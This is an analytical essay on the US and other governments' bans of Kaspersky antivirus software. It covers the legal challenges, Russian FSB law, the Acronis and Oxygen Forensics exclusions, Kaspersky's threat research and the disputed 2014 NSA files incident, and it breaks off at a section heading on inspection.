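# Kaspersky and the debate over trusting Russian-origin security software and foreign AI models

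## How antivirus software works and how governments came to ban Kaspersky

Kaspersky is a Moscow-based computer security company that sells antivirus software to households, businesses and governments, and is known for exposing state-run hacking operations. The United States ordered its products removed from federal computers in 2017 and banned their sale in the rest of the American market in 2024. Neither time did it publish proof that the company had used its software against a customer. The bans raise the question of whether a government may exclude a good security product because of its maker's home country, without public proof of misuse. Governments have used similar reasoning against the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek.

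Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder, majority owner and chief executive, is a Russian national who lives in Russia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the decision by which the US Commerce Department prohibited the company's antivirus and cybersecurity products. American customers dealt with Kaspersky Lab, Inc., a Massachusetts corporation owned by Kaspersky Labs Limited, a British company with headquarters in Moscow. A Russian company, AO Kaspersky Lab, holds the rights to the software and is a subsidiary of another Russian company, OOO Kaspersky Group, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Kaspersky Lab Leadership in Response to Continued Cybersecurity Risks*. Kaspersky has over 400 million users and 270,000 corporate clients worldwide, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department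 Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024).

### What the software does on a computer

Antivirus software runs with privileged access, meaning it can read and change almost everything on a computer, including the core of the operating system (the kernel). Unlike a word processor, an antivirus program needs this access because malicious software that reaches the kernel can hide its files from every program running above it. An outside hacker has to find a flaw and work up to these permissions, but customers grant them to the antivirus maker when they install the program. A hostile maker could use them to read any document, change settings or switch off other defences. Judge David Tatel of the federal appeals court in Washington, in an opinion discussed below, compared an attacker who exploits antivirus software to a thief with a security guard's master key.

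The program then scans each file a user downloads or opens, comparing it with a library of signatures that describe known malicious files. A signature might be a fingerprint of the whole file or a distinctive sequence of code. Signatures can match harmless content too. Someone who controlled the library could add one that matched a phrase in a contract or a classification marking, and the scanner would find every file containing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised a similar concern about Kaspersky's threat indicators, which are proprietary, can change daily and could be used to search for sensitive information.

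The scanner sends some of what it finds to its maker, including suspicious files and details of the device. This data is called telemetry. Kaspersky collects it through a cloud service, the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), which returns verdicts on files. This helps customers, because a new virus found on one machine can be blocked on others soon afterwards. But the same channel could carry chosen documents out of an organisation, which would have trouble noticing. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI (2022), described the connection between antivirus software and its maker as permanent, encrypted and impossible to check. Even without taking documents, a hostile maker could learn which machines run which software and pass that information to hackers looking for a way in.

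Finally, antivirus programs receive two kinds of updates. Signature updates are regular downloads that specify which files to treat as malicious, and code updates replace parts of the program itself. Customers generally let both install automatically, because a delay leaves them exposed to new malware. A clean inspection therefore provides little assurance about the program after its next update. A hostile maker could send a malicious component to one target and harmless updates to everyone else. It could also simply withhold a signature from a chosen customer so that a known piece of malware gets through, which the victim would find hard to distinguish from an ordinary delay.

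All of this applies to any antivirus maker in any country, so the access alone cannot justify excluding Kaspersky while keeping its competitors. The case for excluding only Kaspersky must also rest on who can direct the company, which is why the legal powers of the FSB, Russia's main domestic security agency, matter. According to the BSI, a Russian manufacturer could attack on its own account, be forced to act, or be hacked by someone who spied on it or used it against its own customers. The risk of compulsion depends on a supplier's home state, though hackers can break into a supplier anywhere.

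### From federal computers to a statute

American officials began voicing these worries publicly around the start of 2017. At a Senate hearing that year, Senator Marco Rubio asked six heads of intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no. In September the Department of Homeland Security issued a binding operational directive, a compulsory order to federal agencies. According to *BOD 17-01* from CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems and report how many machines ran them. They had to send the department a removal plan, including costs and replacements, by day 60, start carrying it out at day 90, and then report every 30 days until the products were gone.

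The Department of Homeland Security (2017) did not have to show that anyone had misused the software, because the statute it cited allows a directive to address a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk. SecurityWeek reported that the department pointed to the products' broad access and elevated privileges, and to ties between the company and Russian intelligence. The order excluded national security systems, certain military and intelligence systems, and Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, but its effects extended beyond the systems it covered. Within days, *Confusion hits consumer market over US ban of Kaspersky* (Pisani and Nakashima, 2017) reported that Best Buy and Office Depot had said they would stop selling the software.

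Congress then went further. The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed in July to bar Kaspersky software from the Defense Department, and Senator Jeanne Shaheen moved to extend the bar to every federal agency. A version of her amendment became section 1634 of the annual defence authorisation act, which the president signed in December 2017. From 1 October 2018, the act banned the entire federal government from using any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". That wording extended the ban to Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, and the statute had no exemption for national security systems.

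### Why the court upheld the ban

Kaspersky sued twice, once over the directive and once over the statute. It mainly argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The appeals court rejected this argument on 30 November 2018 in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018).

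A law is a bill of attainder if it singles someone out and punishes them. The government conceded that section 1634 singled out Kaspersky, so the remaining question was whether the law punished the company. American courts have three tests for punishment. The most important is whether the burden, given its kind and severity, reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment. The fit does not have to be close, and a challenger has to show that the burden is so disproportionate that the stated purpose seems to be a pretext. Tatel found no such disproportion. Protecting federal networks was a legitimate aim, Russia had shown it was able and willing to attack them, and removing a risk is an ordinary way of dealing with it. Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences".

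Kaspersky proposed gentler alternatives. Congress could have set an expiry date for the ban, let agencies keep the software if the company left Russia, or relied on the normal procedure for debarring federal contractors. The court answered that debarment would stop future contracts but leave installed software in place, so the risk to the government would remain.

Many security firms do business in Russia, keep servers there or use Russian networks, and Kaspersky's better argument, at least as policy, was that Congress should have written one rule for all of them. The court replied that the experts who testified had warned about Kaspersky and not about the others, that the company had identified no product equally open to exploitation, and that Congress may deal with the most urgent problem first. These reasons defeat the claim that the ban was a punishment, but they do not show that a general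 rule would have been worse, which the court did not need to decide.

The court resolved the other two tests more easily. One compares the law with historical punishments, such as statutes that barred former Confederates and communists from certain occupations. Tatel thought the comparison was strained, because a company's reputation is a commercial asset and Kaspersky could keep selling to everyone else. To him, the statute amounted to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". The last test is whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish. Kaspersky could cite only a few public remarks by Senator Shaheen, which the court read as a wish to protect federal systems. The suit over the directive also failed, because striking down the directive would have achieved nothing while the broader statute stood.

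The case ended at the pleading stage, before any trial of the facts, so the ruling was not a finding that Kaspersky was dangerous, though people sometimes treat it as one. The judges used the congressional hearings only as evidence of what Congress had heard, not of whether it was true. The complaint by Kaspersky Lab (2018) stated that Homeland Security officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. The company could have been right about that and still lost. The court also stressed that private buyers could still use the products as they pleased, which stopped being true six years later.

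### The market-wide ban of 2024

On 25 August 2021, the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to review Kaspersky's sales to Americans in general. Executive Order 13873 lets Commerce prohibit transactions in information technology from suppliers under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if it finds an undue or unacceptable risk. In March 2022, the Federal Communications Commission added Kaspersky's security products to its list of threats to national security. Commerce subpoenaed the company in May 2022, served it with a proposed prohibition in October 2023 and received its written defence in January 2024.

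The Commerce Department announced the Final Determination on 20 June 2024. The department based it on Russia's jurisdiction over the company, the software's access to customers' data, and the opportunity to plant malware or withhold updates. Kaspersky had offered to change its operations, but the department judged the changes insufficient and put its detailed reasons in an appendix that it withheld as business confidential.

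From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could make no new agreements with Americans for the products covered by the ban. From 29 September, it could no longer send them signature or code updates or operate KSN on their systems, and it became illegal to resell the products, license them for resale or integrate them into other companies' products. The September date mattered most to existing customers, because antivirus software quickly loses its value without updates. Commerce did not penalise people who kept using the software, but told them that they did so at their own risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted purely informational services such as threat intelligence, although CISA's page on the 2017 directive now describes the 2024 ban as having no exceptions.

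Two further measures came out the same week, on different legal grounds. Commerce added AO Kaspersky Lab, OOO Kaspersky Group and the British company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms on it. It said the firms had cooperated with Russian military and intelligence authorities in support of the state's "cyber intelligence objectives". The allegation concerned the firms' conduct as well as their location, but the Bureau of Industry and Security gave no details in its announcement. A day later the Treasury sanctioned twelve executives, including the chief operating, technology and legal officers, on the ground that they worked in Russia's technology sector. The sanctions froze any assets they had in the United States. It did not sanction the company or Eugene Kaspersky. Kaspersky (2024) called the sanctions "unjustified and baseless" and said that recent American decisions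 rested on geopolitics and "theoretical concerns" instead of an evaluation of its products.

### What other governments did

On 15 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's BSI rated the risk from Kaspersky's antivirus software as high and recommended replacing it, but did not ban it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the BSI issued the warning without proof of a concrete threat. Kaspersky's German arm has since complained to the BSI's president about the agency's handling of the warning, and Michels, in *Kaspersky-Warnung*, forwarded the complaint with a request for parliamentary scrutiny. Canada's Treasury Board removed Kaspersky's applications from government-issued mobile devices in October 2023. Australia went further on 21 February 2025, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective security directions under PSPF*. The department's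 *PSPF Direction Update* (2025) requires government entities to block the installation of Kaspersky products on all their systems and devices and to remove any they find.

These measures differ in how far they restrict choice, and so in the justification they need. A warning leaves the choice with the user, although a high-risk rating from a national security agency can drive away many of a company's customers. With a purchasing ban, or a ban on government devices, the state decides what to run on its own machines, as any cautious customer might. The American court upheld this kind of measure in 2018. A market-wide ban takes the choice away from private buyers who may have weighed the risk and accepted it. A government would presumably need stronger grounds for that, yet the public case for the American ban of 2024 relies on much the same points about access and jurisdiction as the directive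 of 2017.

The American measures appear to have remained unchanged through 2026. In June of that year, Ukraine's state communications security service expanded its list of prohibited software and network equipment from 40 entries to 416. The additions included Kaspersky and Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus program, according to Sizov (2026), in *Держспецзв’язку розширила перелік забороненого програмного забезпечення та мережевого обладнання*. The service drew on existing sanctions decisions to compile the list, and urged public bodies and firms that work with state information to check their systems against it.

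Some people would exclude suppliers by jurisdiction, denying privileged access to any supplier that a hostile state can compel, however good its record. Others would judge suppliers by conduct, and want a government to show that a company has misused its access before excluding it. A third group would put every supplier through the same technical tests, wherever it comes from, and exclude the products that fail.

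## The case for exclusion: Russian law and access to customers' computers

People who would exclude suppliers by jurisdiction can accept that Kaspersky makes good software and has behaved well so far. They worry about what Moscow could make the company do later. If the Russian state could reach foreign computers through Kaspersky, it would have reason to save that access for a war or crisis, because using it might expose it and lose the company its foreign customers. A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence against access held in reserve than against routine, large-scale spying, which somebody would probably have noticed by now. A government that insisted on proof might get it only after a successful attack.

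The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its 2024 Final Determination that even if Kaspersky's products made their customers safer, they would not necessarily make the country safer. It asked whether Russia could use the products "strategically to cause harm to the United States". A household might reasonably accept a small chance of Russian spying in return for good virus protection, but Commerce had to consider that chance across every American user, including companies that run critical infrastructure.

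### Commerce's three findings

The department's first finding was that Kaspersky is under Russian jurisdiction. The company does much of its design, development and supply work in Russia, and its founder lives there. The bureau concluded that Kaspersky must comply with any Russian government request for help or information. The other two findings depend on this strong claim about Russian law.

The second finding concerned sensitive data. Several thousand Kaspersky employees, in Russia and elsewhere, write the software, compile the signatures and manage the threat information sent to customers. Kaspersky replied that its operations in Russia had access only to aggregated data or data that could not be traced to a particular person. The bureau disagreed because the company set its own limits on access, which its leaders could change at will and its engineers could find ways around. The bureau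 also noted that Kaspersky's standard licence terms covered device identifiers, registration details, location and the versions of other software on the device, which together could identify someone. For some services, the terms also allowed the company to locate a lost device and operate its camera.

The point about internal rules seems more important, because they can stop a curious employee but offer little protection if the state gives an order to the people who write them. The bureau also worried about products that contain Kaspersky code under another company's brand, because their users may not know whose software they are running.

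The third finding was that Kaspersky could install malicious software on a customer's computer or withhold the signatures that would protect it. Kaspersky pointed to its safeguards against malicious code, but the bureau answered that the company would not have to plant anything. Kaspersky's researchers, who scan for viruses worldwide, are often among the first to learn of new flaws in other companies' software. The company could tell the Russian government about a new flaw and list the devices that have it, and government hackers could then break in themselves.

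An investigator who examined the victim's computer would find an ordinary intrusion and nothing wrong with the antivirus program. This makes the scenario hard to prove, and equally hard to rule out by checking Kaspersky's code.

### What the Russian statutes require

The American government based its reading of Russian law largely on a report that Professor Peter Maggs wrote for the Department of Homeland Security in December 2017. Kaspersky commissioned a reply from Kaj Hober, a professor at Uppsala University in Sweden who has researched and taught Soviet and Russian law for more than 30 years. In *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober* (2019), he examined three laws and concluded that most of the specific duties in dispute do not apply to Kaspersky.

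The most important of the three is Federal Law 40-FZ of 1995, which governs the FSB. Article 13(m) entitles the agency to receive "information required to perform the duties assigned" to it from any enterprise, free of charge, unless another federal law forbids the disclosure. Hober argues that this gives the FSB a right to receive information but does not oblige anyone to provide it. The distinction is thin, because the right would be of little use if every company could ignore it.

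Hober, Kaspersky's own expert, concedes the general point on which Commerce relied. He writes that under Article 15(3) private enterprises have "an obligation to assist the Federal Security Service in its activities", if asked, in the circumstances and on the conditions that the law lays down. He does not specify those conditions, and he notes that the law gives no details of how the FSB is to carry out its work. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kaspersky did not dispute, in its answers to subpoenas or in its written defence, that it had to comply with FSB requests.

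The remaining disagreement is over which requests the duty covers. Commerce treats it as covering any request, while Hober holds that a request binds a company only if it falls within the FSB's legal powers. Kaspersky's silence before Commerce does not settle this, because a company can accept that it must answer lawful requests without accepting that the FSB may lawfully order it to attack its customers. Neither Hober nor the public part of the Final Determination cites a provision of Russian law that expressly requires a company to alter its software or search a foreign customer's files. But "assist" is a broad word, and foreign customers have no say in how the FSB interprets it.

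Hober makes a stronger argument that Article 15(5) of the same law does not apply to Kaspersky. That article places extra obligations on companies that provide postal or electronic communications services, and Hober argues that Kaspersky provides no such services. These obligations form part of the legal basis for SORM, the system through which the state intercepts telephone and internet traffic using equipment at the providers.

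Much the same argument arises over Federal Law 149-FZ of 2006, on information. Article 10.1 covers "organisers of dissemination of information on the Internet", a category that includes messaging services. The Yarovaya amendments of 2016, named after the legislator Irina Yarovaya, require telecommunications operators to store the content of calls and messages for up to six months, and records of who contacted whom for three years. Article 10.1 services must also keep users' messages for a time and give the FSB whatever it needs to decrypt them. If Kaspersky belonged in that category, the FSB might be able to demand the keys that protect traffic between customers and KSN, Kaspersky's cloud service.

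Hober says Kaspersky does not belong there because it neither carries messages between internet users nor spreads information to an undefined group of people. That seems the more natural reading for an antivirus company. He goes too far when he adds that Kaspersky runs no information systems or programs intended for internet users, since KSN is a cloud service that exchanges data with them. His conclusion probably holds without that claim. His analysis covers the law and the company's business as of January 2019.

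The last statute is Federal Law 144-FZ of 1995, on operational-investigative activity, which regulates surveillance and similar inquiries by the security services. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of his report, Maggs thought companies like Kaspersky might have to help with such inquiries, for example by installing FSB equipment to obtain information stored on computers. Hober replies that Article 8 allows investigators to obtain computer information but contains nothing about private companies installing equipment. He adds that under Article 15 investigators cooperate with people who have agreed to help, and their demands bind others only if those demands are lawful. The Article 15 argument gives Kaspersky only limited help, since it implies that lawful demands are binding.

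Hober has a reasonable case, based on the legal text alone, that Kaspersky need not install interception equipment, store messages or surrender keys. But he has no argument against the general duty to assist, which was all Commerce needed for its case. Interception equipment would mostly matter for traffic that passes through Russia. An American customer has more to fear from an instruction to Kaspersky's engineers, who can already access the customer's machine.

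### Whether a Russian company could refuse

Many who favour exclusion would say that no Russian company could refuse a serious demand from the FSB, whatever the wording of these laws. Hober lists several protections. The FSB can second its officers to a private company only if the head of the company agrees, and a company can appeal to the courts or to a prosecutor against unlawful investigative measures. The president, the government, parliament and the Prosecutor General have some role in supervising the agency. But the courts, prosecutors and supervisory bodies belong to the same state that would be making the request. Kaspersky's owner and many of its staff live in Russia, where the authorities have plenty of ways to punish a refusal. A foreign customer would presumably never hear of the request and so could not challenge it.

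This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what would happen under pressure. It doesn't show how likely the FSB is to apply that pressure, or whether it ever has. It also leaves a company with no legal defence, because even a good argument about Article 15 is useless if the Russian authorities would ignore it. Other governments can compel their own companies too. This hardly worries the US government when the companies are American, but a country that fears both Russian and American spying would have to compare the two risks.

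A company may also help a state willingly, without being ordered to, if it depends on government contracts or its managers used to work in the security services. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, made this allegation about Kaspersky in a one-page assessment in September 2023, *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users' Data to Russian Intelligence Collection*. ODNI wrote that the company's personal and business alignment with Russian intelligence and law enforcement went back to at least 2015. It described Kaspersky as a contractor to the Russian government whose business decisions serve Moscow's security interests.

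ODNI also made a more serious accusation, that former intelligence officers at Kaspersky, including the founder and several executives, use their positions to share identifying client data with serving officers. If true, this would be actual misuse and would make the argument about what Russia might do almost unnecessary. But ODNI cited no evidence. It named no executive apart from the founder, no customer whose data had leaked, and no date or incident. Commerce's determination nine months later drew on public sources and unclassified information from other agencies, and its public part does not repeat the accusation.

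Some of the other claims on the page are easier for an outsider to check than others. Any specialist would agree that antivirus software has access to everything on a user's system. Hober concedes that Russian law requires companies to assist the FSB. ODNI also claims that the FSB can legally direct Kaspersky to modify its products and search users' systems, which goes beyond anything in the articles that Hober discusses. ODNI said that Kaspersky routes all client data through its cloud network or through internet providers based in Russia. The "or" makes this hard to assess, because Commerce recorded that Kaspersky processed and stored threat data from North American users on servers in Switzerland.

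Kaspersky has denied such ties since the first American ban, the 2017 directive, when Kaspersky Lab (2017) said that it "doesn't have inappropriate ties with any government" and called the allegations completely unfounded. Neither side's evidence is public, so the ODNI page is probably best treated as a sign of what American intelligence believes. It adds little to the public case, which still rests on the legal duty and on antivirus software's access to customers' computers.

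### Acronis and the companies that left

Acronis, which makes backup and security software, is the best available test of whether leaving Russia resolves concerns about what Moscow can compel a company to do. It began in 2001 as a division of SWsoft, which was founded by graduates of a Moscow physics institute, and is now headquartered in Switzerland, according to The Moscow Times' *США запретили госведомствам использовать софт Acronis* (2026). CNews' *Бегство из России не помогло. Власти США запретили софт Acronis* (2026) reports that Acronis left Russia in early 2022 and later passed to the Swedish investment fund EQT X. The United States has still excluded it from its intelligence agencies and now from its civilian ones.

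The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) grew out of the 2017 directive against Kaspersky, according to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). The act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies chaired by a senior White House budget official (Federal Acquisition Security Council, 2021). The council investigates a supplier and can recommend that the government stop buying its products, remove the ones already installed, or both. The Director of National Intelligence then decides for the intelligence agencies, the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, and the Defense Department for the military.

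The Director of National Intelligence issued the first public order, against Acronis, in September 2025. The council had recommended it, as the law firm Wiley noted in *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* (2025). The order barred the company and its affiliates from intelligence purchases and required agencies to remove their products from intelligence systems. Contractors also may not supply Acronis products to the agencies it covers under new or modified contracts, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). For more information, the public listing referred readers to an announcement on JWICS, the intelligence agencies' top-secret network, as Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* shows.

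Acronis kept trying to win back American agencies as customers, and on 31 July 2026 Intelligence Online's *L'entreprise suisse de cybersécurité Acronis souhaite renouer avec Washington* (2026) reported that the company had hired a lobbying firm to help. The Department of Homeland Security's order against Acronis has the same date, but the department did not publish a notice of it until 30 October.

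According to Wiley's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026), civilian agencies had to stop buying Acronis products immediately and remove them within 180 days, by 27 January 2027. The order also covers systems that contractors run for an agency and products bought through resellers. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, with a compelling justification and other ways of reducing the risk, but that period expired a month before the notice appeared. Until the products are removed, DHS encourages agencies to log more activity and watch for signs that data is leaving their networks.

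The department also gave its reasons publicly. According to Wiley's summary, they include the privileged or root access that Acronis tools have to customers' systems, which lets the tools see and control much of what they protect. But backup software from any company needs broad access, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The company's history seems to explain the rest. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny* that officials had examined Acronis's Russian ties under several administrations. According to a former Homeland Security employee cited by The Moscow Times, they looked into whether Russian employees still worked on the products.

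At least three rules could explain the decision. One would exclude companies currently under Russian jurisdiction. It does not fit Acronis well, since the company is Swiss and its owner Swedish, unless people in Russia were still involved in making the software. A second would exclude companies based on their staff and ties, which the former official's account suggests investigators considered. A company could in principle satisfy that rule by moving its developers, cutting its connections and letting someone verify the changes. The strictest would exclude every company with Russian roots, whatever changes it had made, on the theory that code written in Russia might still contain something harmful or that old relationships continue after a company moves.

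Scrutiny of Acronis lasted almost ten years, so it began well before the company left Russia, but the orders came three and four years after it left. This slightly suggests that jurisdiction was not the main concern, since one might otherwise have expected action sooner. But bureaucratic delay could explain the timing just as well. According to Crowell & Moring, the government issued the contract clauses that make contractors obey such orders less than two years before the first order. The classified file may also contain something specific about Acronis that is unrelated to any general rule.

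Oxygen Forensics, a Virginia company, sold software for extracting data from phones to customers including the Secret Service and the Department of War. *US-Based Digital Forensics Firm Hid its Russian Ownership from U.S. Government Customers* (Zetter, 2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, Russian nationals owned the company and its software came from developers in Russia. *Phone-hacking company that won U.S. security agency contracts hid Russian ownership* (Starks, 2026) reported that two of its leaders had been arrested on a charge of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The case concerns alleged deception, and no court has yet ruled on it. If the allegations are true, Oxygen was more exposed to Russian pressure than a company in Zurich whose developers had all left Russia. Anyone who wants to exclude suppliers by jurisdiction would have to find out who owns a company and where its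 programmers live, because its registered address may reveal neither.

The choice of rule also affects how companies behave. In its 2018 court case, Kaspersky suggested that Congress could have let agencies keep its software if the company left Russia. That option would have been worth considering under a rule about staff and ties, which would also give other companies with Russian developers a reason to move them. Leaving would not help these companies with American agencies if the rule were about origin. The US government has not said publicly which rule it applies.

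## The case for Kaspersky: its research, the disputed evidence and outside inspection

People who would judge suppliers by conduct point out that Kaspersky has exposed hackers working for many governments, that nobody has published evidence of it deliberately spying for Russia, and that it lets outsiders examine its code. In its *Principles of cooperation with law enforcement agencies, commercial and public entities*, from around 2017, the company said that more than 85 percent of its revenue came from outside Russia and argued that improper work for any government would hurt its business. That is a decent reason to think Kaspersky would not volunteer to spy on its customers, but a weaker reason to think it would refuse an order, since its owner and staff in Moscow could lose more than revenue.

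### What its researchers have found

Kaspersky published its best-known research on hacking groups and their malware in February 2015. Its researchers had been examining a computer in the Middle East that several hacking groups had infected when they noticed a module that matched none of those groups' tools. By searching for similar code and tracing the servers the module contacted, they uncovered a family of spying programs going back to at least 2001. They called its makers the Equation Group. According to Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015), the researchers counted more than 500 victims, partly from KSN data and partly by taking over some of the internet addresses to which the malware reported.

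The group's most advanced tool rewrote the firmware of hard drives, the built-in code that runs them. Malware hidden there survives even if the owner wipes the disk and reinstalls the operating system. The researchers found only a few victims of this tool and guessed that the group saved it for the most valuable targets. They also found a worm from 2008 that exploited two previously unknown flaws before Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used them. They concluded that the group and Stuxnet's developers were the same or worked closely together.

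Kaspersky did not attribute the Equation Group to a country, but many people believe the group is a state body such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group*. *Revelation of Secret Spyware Could Hamper US Espionage Efforts* (Buel, 2015) reported that intelligence analysts thought the exposure could set back the NSA's spying. This gave American agencies a reason to dislike Kaspersky that was unrelated to its customers' safety, but it does not show that the later bans were retaliation, or that Kaspersky is independent of Moscow, which would be glad to see American operations exposed.

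A better test is whether Kaspersky exposes Russian operations. The same Middle Eastern computer was also infected with Turla, the malware of a Russian-speaking group that Kaspersky had already published research on. Its earlier study of the Epic Turla campaign described attacks on hundreds of computers in dozens of countries, including computers at ministries and embassies. The US government later attributed Turla to the FSB. If that is right, Kaspersky publicised the tools of the agency that critics suspect of directing the company.

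In 2023 Kaspersky discovered an attack on its own employees' iPhones. Researchers monitoring the company's Wi-Fi network noticed odd traffic from several of the phones. They could not inspect the phones from the inside, so they made backups and reconstructed events from file timestamps. Kaspersky (2023) found that the attack began with an iMessage that triggered no alert. Its attachment took over the phone without the owner touching anything, downloaded more software and then deleted the message. The oldest traces of the campaign, which Kaspersky called Operation Triangulation, dated from 2019.

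The attackers used four zero-days, flaws that the maker has not yet had a chance to fix, and Apple patched all four after Kaspersky reported them. One involved a hardware feature that Apple had never documented. The attackers could change protected memory by writing to registers that the phone's own firmware did not use. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) published the details in *Operation Triangulation* so that others could check them, and admitted that they did not know how the attackers had learned of the feature. The researchers had thought that a custom hash protected it, but Hector Martin, an outside hardware specialist, worked out that the "hash" was an error-correction code, which changed their view of the feature's purpose. The Stack reported that Russian agencies blamed the NSA for the attack.

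In March 2026, Google and the security firm iVerify described Coruna, a kit for attacking iPhones that had passed between several groups of hackers. Kaspersky's *Coruna* reported that one of the kit's five kernel exploits was an updated version of the one used in Triangulation. So a tool built for espionage had reached ordinary criminals, who could use it against anyone with an unpatched phone.

In March 2025, Kaspersky's products caught an attack on Russian media outlets, universities and government bodies. Victims received personalised links to what looked like a policy forum, and opening the link in Chrome was enough to infect the computer. The attack escaped Chrome's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the machine, by exploiting a quirk of Windows, which uses the number -2 to mean "the current thread". A web page's process passed that number to Chrome's main process,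 which converted it into real access to one of its own threads. Google fixed the flaw, and Firefox's developers then found and fixed a similar one. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* linked the hackers' tools to Memento Labs, an Italian spyware company formerly called Hacking Team.

The company's work on AI security is more ordinary. Kaspersky's *How to protect a company from attacks through AI agents*, from November 2026, advises employers on staff use of unapproved AI tools, fake installers and malicious MCP servers (programs that connect AI agents to outside data and tools).

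### The NSA files

In October 2017 The Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had stolen secret NSA material from the home computer of a worker who used Kaspersky's antivirus. The New York Times then reported that Israeli hackers had broken into Kaspersky's network, found NSA code there and alerted the agency, according to Gershkovich (2018), in *The Specter of Kaspersky Looms Over Russian Cybersecurity Firms*. This is the closest thing to a public case of misuse, and people on both sides of the debate cite it.

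Kaspersky searched its old telemetry and found one incident that seemed to match the newspaper's report, although it dated from 2014 and the newspaper had given 2015. Kaspersky dated the first alert to 11 September 2014, when its antivirus flagged what looked like Equation Group malware on an American user's computer. The company was already investigating the group and had sent out test signatures to find more of its tools. According to Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*, the computer was in or near Baltimore, and the antivirus flagged 37 different files, some apparently on removable drives.

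The program uploaded those files automatically. One was a compressed archive, which it uploaded whole because some of the files inside matched the signatures. An analyst who opened the archive found malware, what appeared to be its source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst told the chief executive, who had the archive deleted. Kaspersky kept only the malware programs, and later required analysts to delete any classified material they collect by accident.

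The investigators also found that on 4 October the user had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office containing a backdoor. They inferred that the user had switched off the antivirus to run it. Russian criminals sold the backdoor on underground forums, and someone with an apparently Chinese name had registered its control servers. The antivirus raised 121 other kinds of alert on the same machine within two months. If this is accurate, several groups of hackers could have taken the NSA files without Kaspersky's help.

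The credibility of each part of this account depends on its source. Court records support the first part. In December 2017, a former NSA developer pleaded guilty to keeping classified material at home. The plea confirms that the material left the agency, but not how anyone else obtained it.

The claims about the upload, the deletion and the backdoor rest on Kaspersky's word. Its account is detailed and includes the awkward admission that its software sent classified documents from an American home to the company's systems. But only Kaspersky holds the logs, and nobody outside the company saw the deletion. Kaspersky offered to give all the data to an independent auditor. Investigators in 2017 had to search old alerts for the incident, which is a little odd given that the chief executive had personally ordered the deletion.

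The most serious claim, that Russian hackers used Kaspersky's software to find the files, comes from unnamed people who described the investigation to reporters. The NSA declined to comment on Kaspersky's review, according to Fortune (2017). Robert Hannigan, a former director of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that "solid evidence" had built up and that governments could not publish it, but he would not discuss the NSA case. His judgement deserves some weight, though outsiders cannot check it.

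### Why collection and searching can look alike

If Israeli hackers did watch Kaspersky's analysts at work, they might have seen signatures that matched NSA tools, followed by NSA files arriving from an American's computer. A spying operation would look like this, but so would ordinary research into NSA malware, because a signature that finds the Equation Group's tools on a victim's machine will also find them on their developer's machine.

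Kaspersky's second example was a signature that one of its analysts wrote in 2015, containing the patterns "\*secret\*", "\*pass\*" and "\*.pdf". An observer could easily have mistaken it for a search of customers' documents. According to the company, the signature was meant to detect malware called TeamSpy, which contained those patterns because it searched for such files. To avoid false alarms, the signature also required the name of a folder that TeamSpy used. Kaspersky said it had checked its databases and had never written a signature for a known classification marking, and it denied the report that its software searched for "top secret".

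To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the full text of the signature, the list of machines that received it and, most importantly, a record of what happened to the files afterwards. Even if Kaspersky collected the archive innocently, an employee could have passed it on, or Russian intelligence could have been inside the network without the company's knowledge. Kaspersky found no sign of any intruder except the one behind Duqu 2.0, malware it had discovered on its own network and disclosed. Finding no others is only modest reassurance, because skilled hackers can go unnoticed for a long time.

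The incident shows that the worry about privileged access is realistic, because by the company's own account secret documents reached it through the product's normal operation. It does not prove that Kaspersky spied for Russia, but an agency with classified networks could reasonably act on the access risk alone. The 2017 directive would not have prevented this leak, since it covered federal systems and the files were on a home computer.

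The company's dealings with the FSB are also less clear-cut than either side suggests. In its statement of principles, Kaspersky lists the FSB among the many agencies it helps to fight cybercrime, along with Interpol, Europol and the City of London Police, and describes its own role as purely technical. It also says that no government had ever asked it for a backdoor, and no police force for users' data. But a Russian hacker posted court papers online in 2017, and one of them, from April 2015, described an operation against cybercriminals that Kaspersky and the FSB carried out together on Kaspersky's premises. Andrei Soldatov, a journalist who writes about Russian intelligence, told Gershkovich that Kaspersky's staff had been participants, not just experts. Mark Galeotti, a scholar of Russian security, noted that any big security firm has ties to its own country's intelligence agency, and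 thought the difference lay in the nature of the relationship. The joint work means that Kaspersky and the FSB have cooperated closely, but catching bank thieves is different from spying on foreign customers.

### What inspection can detect

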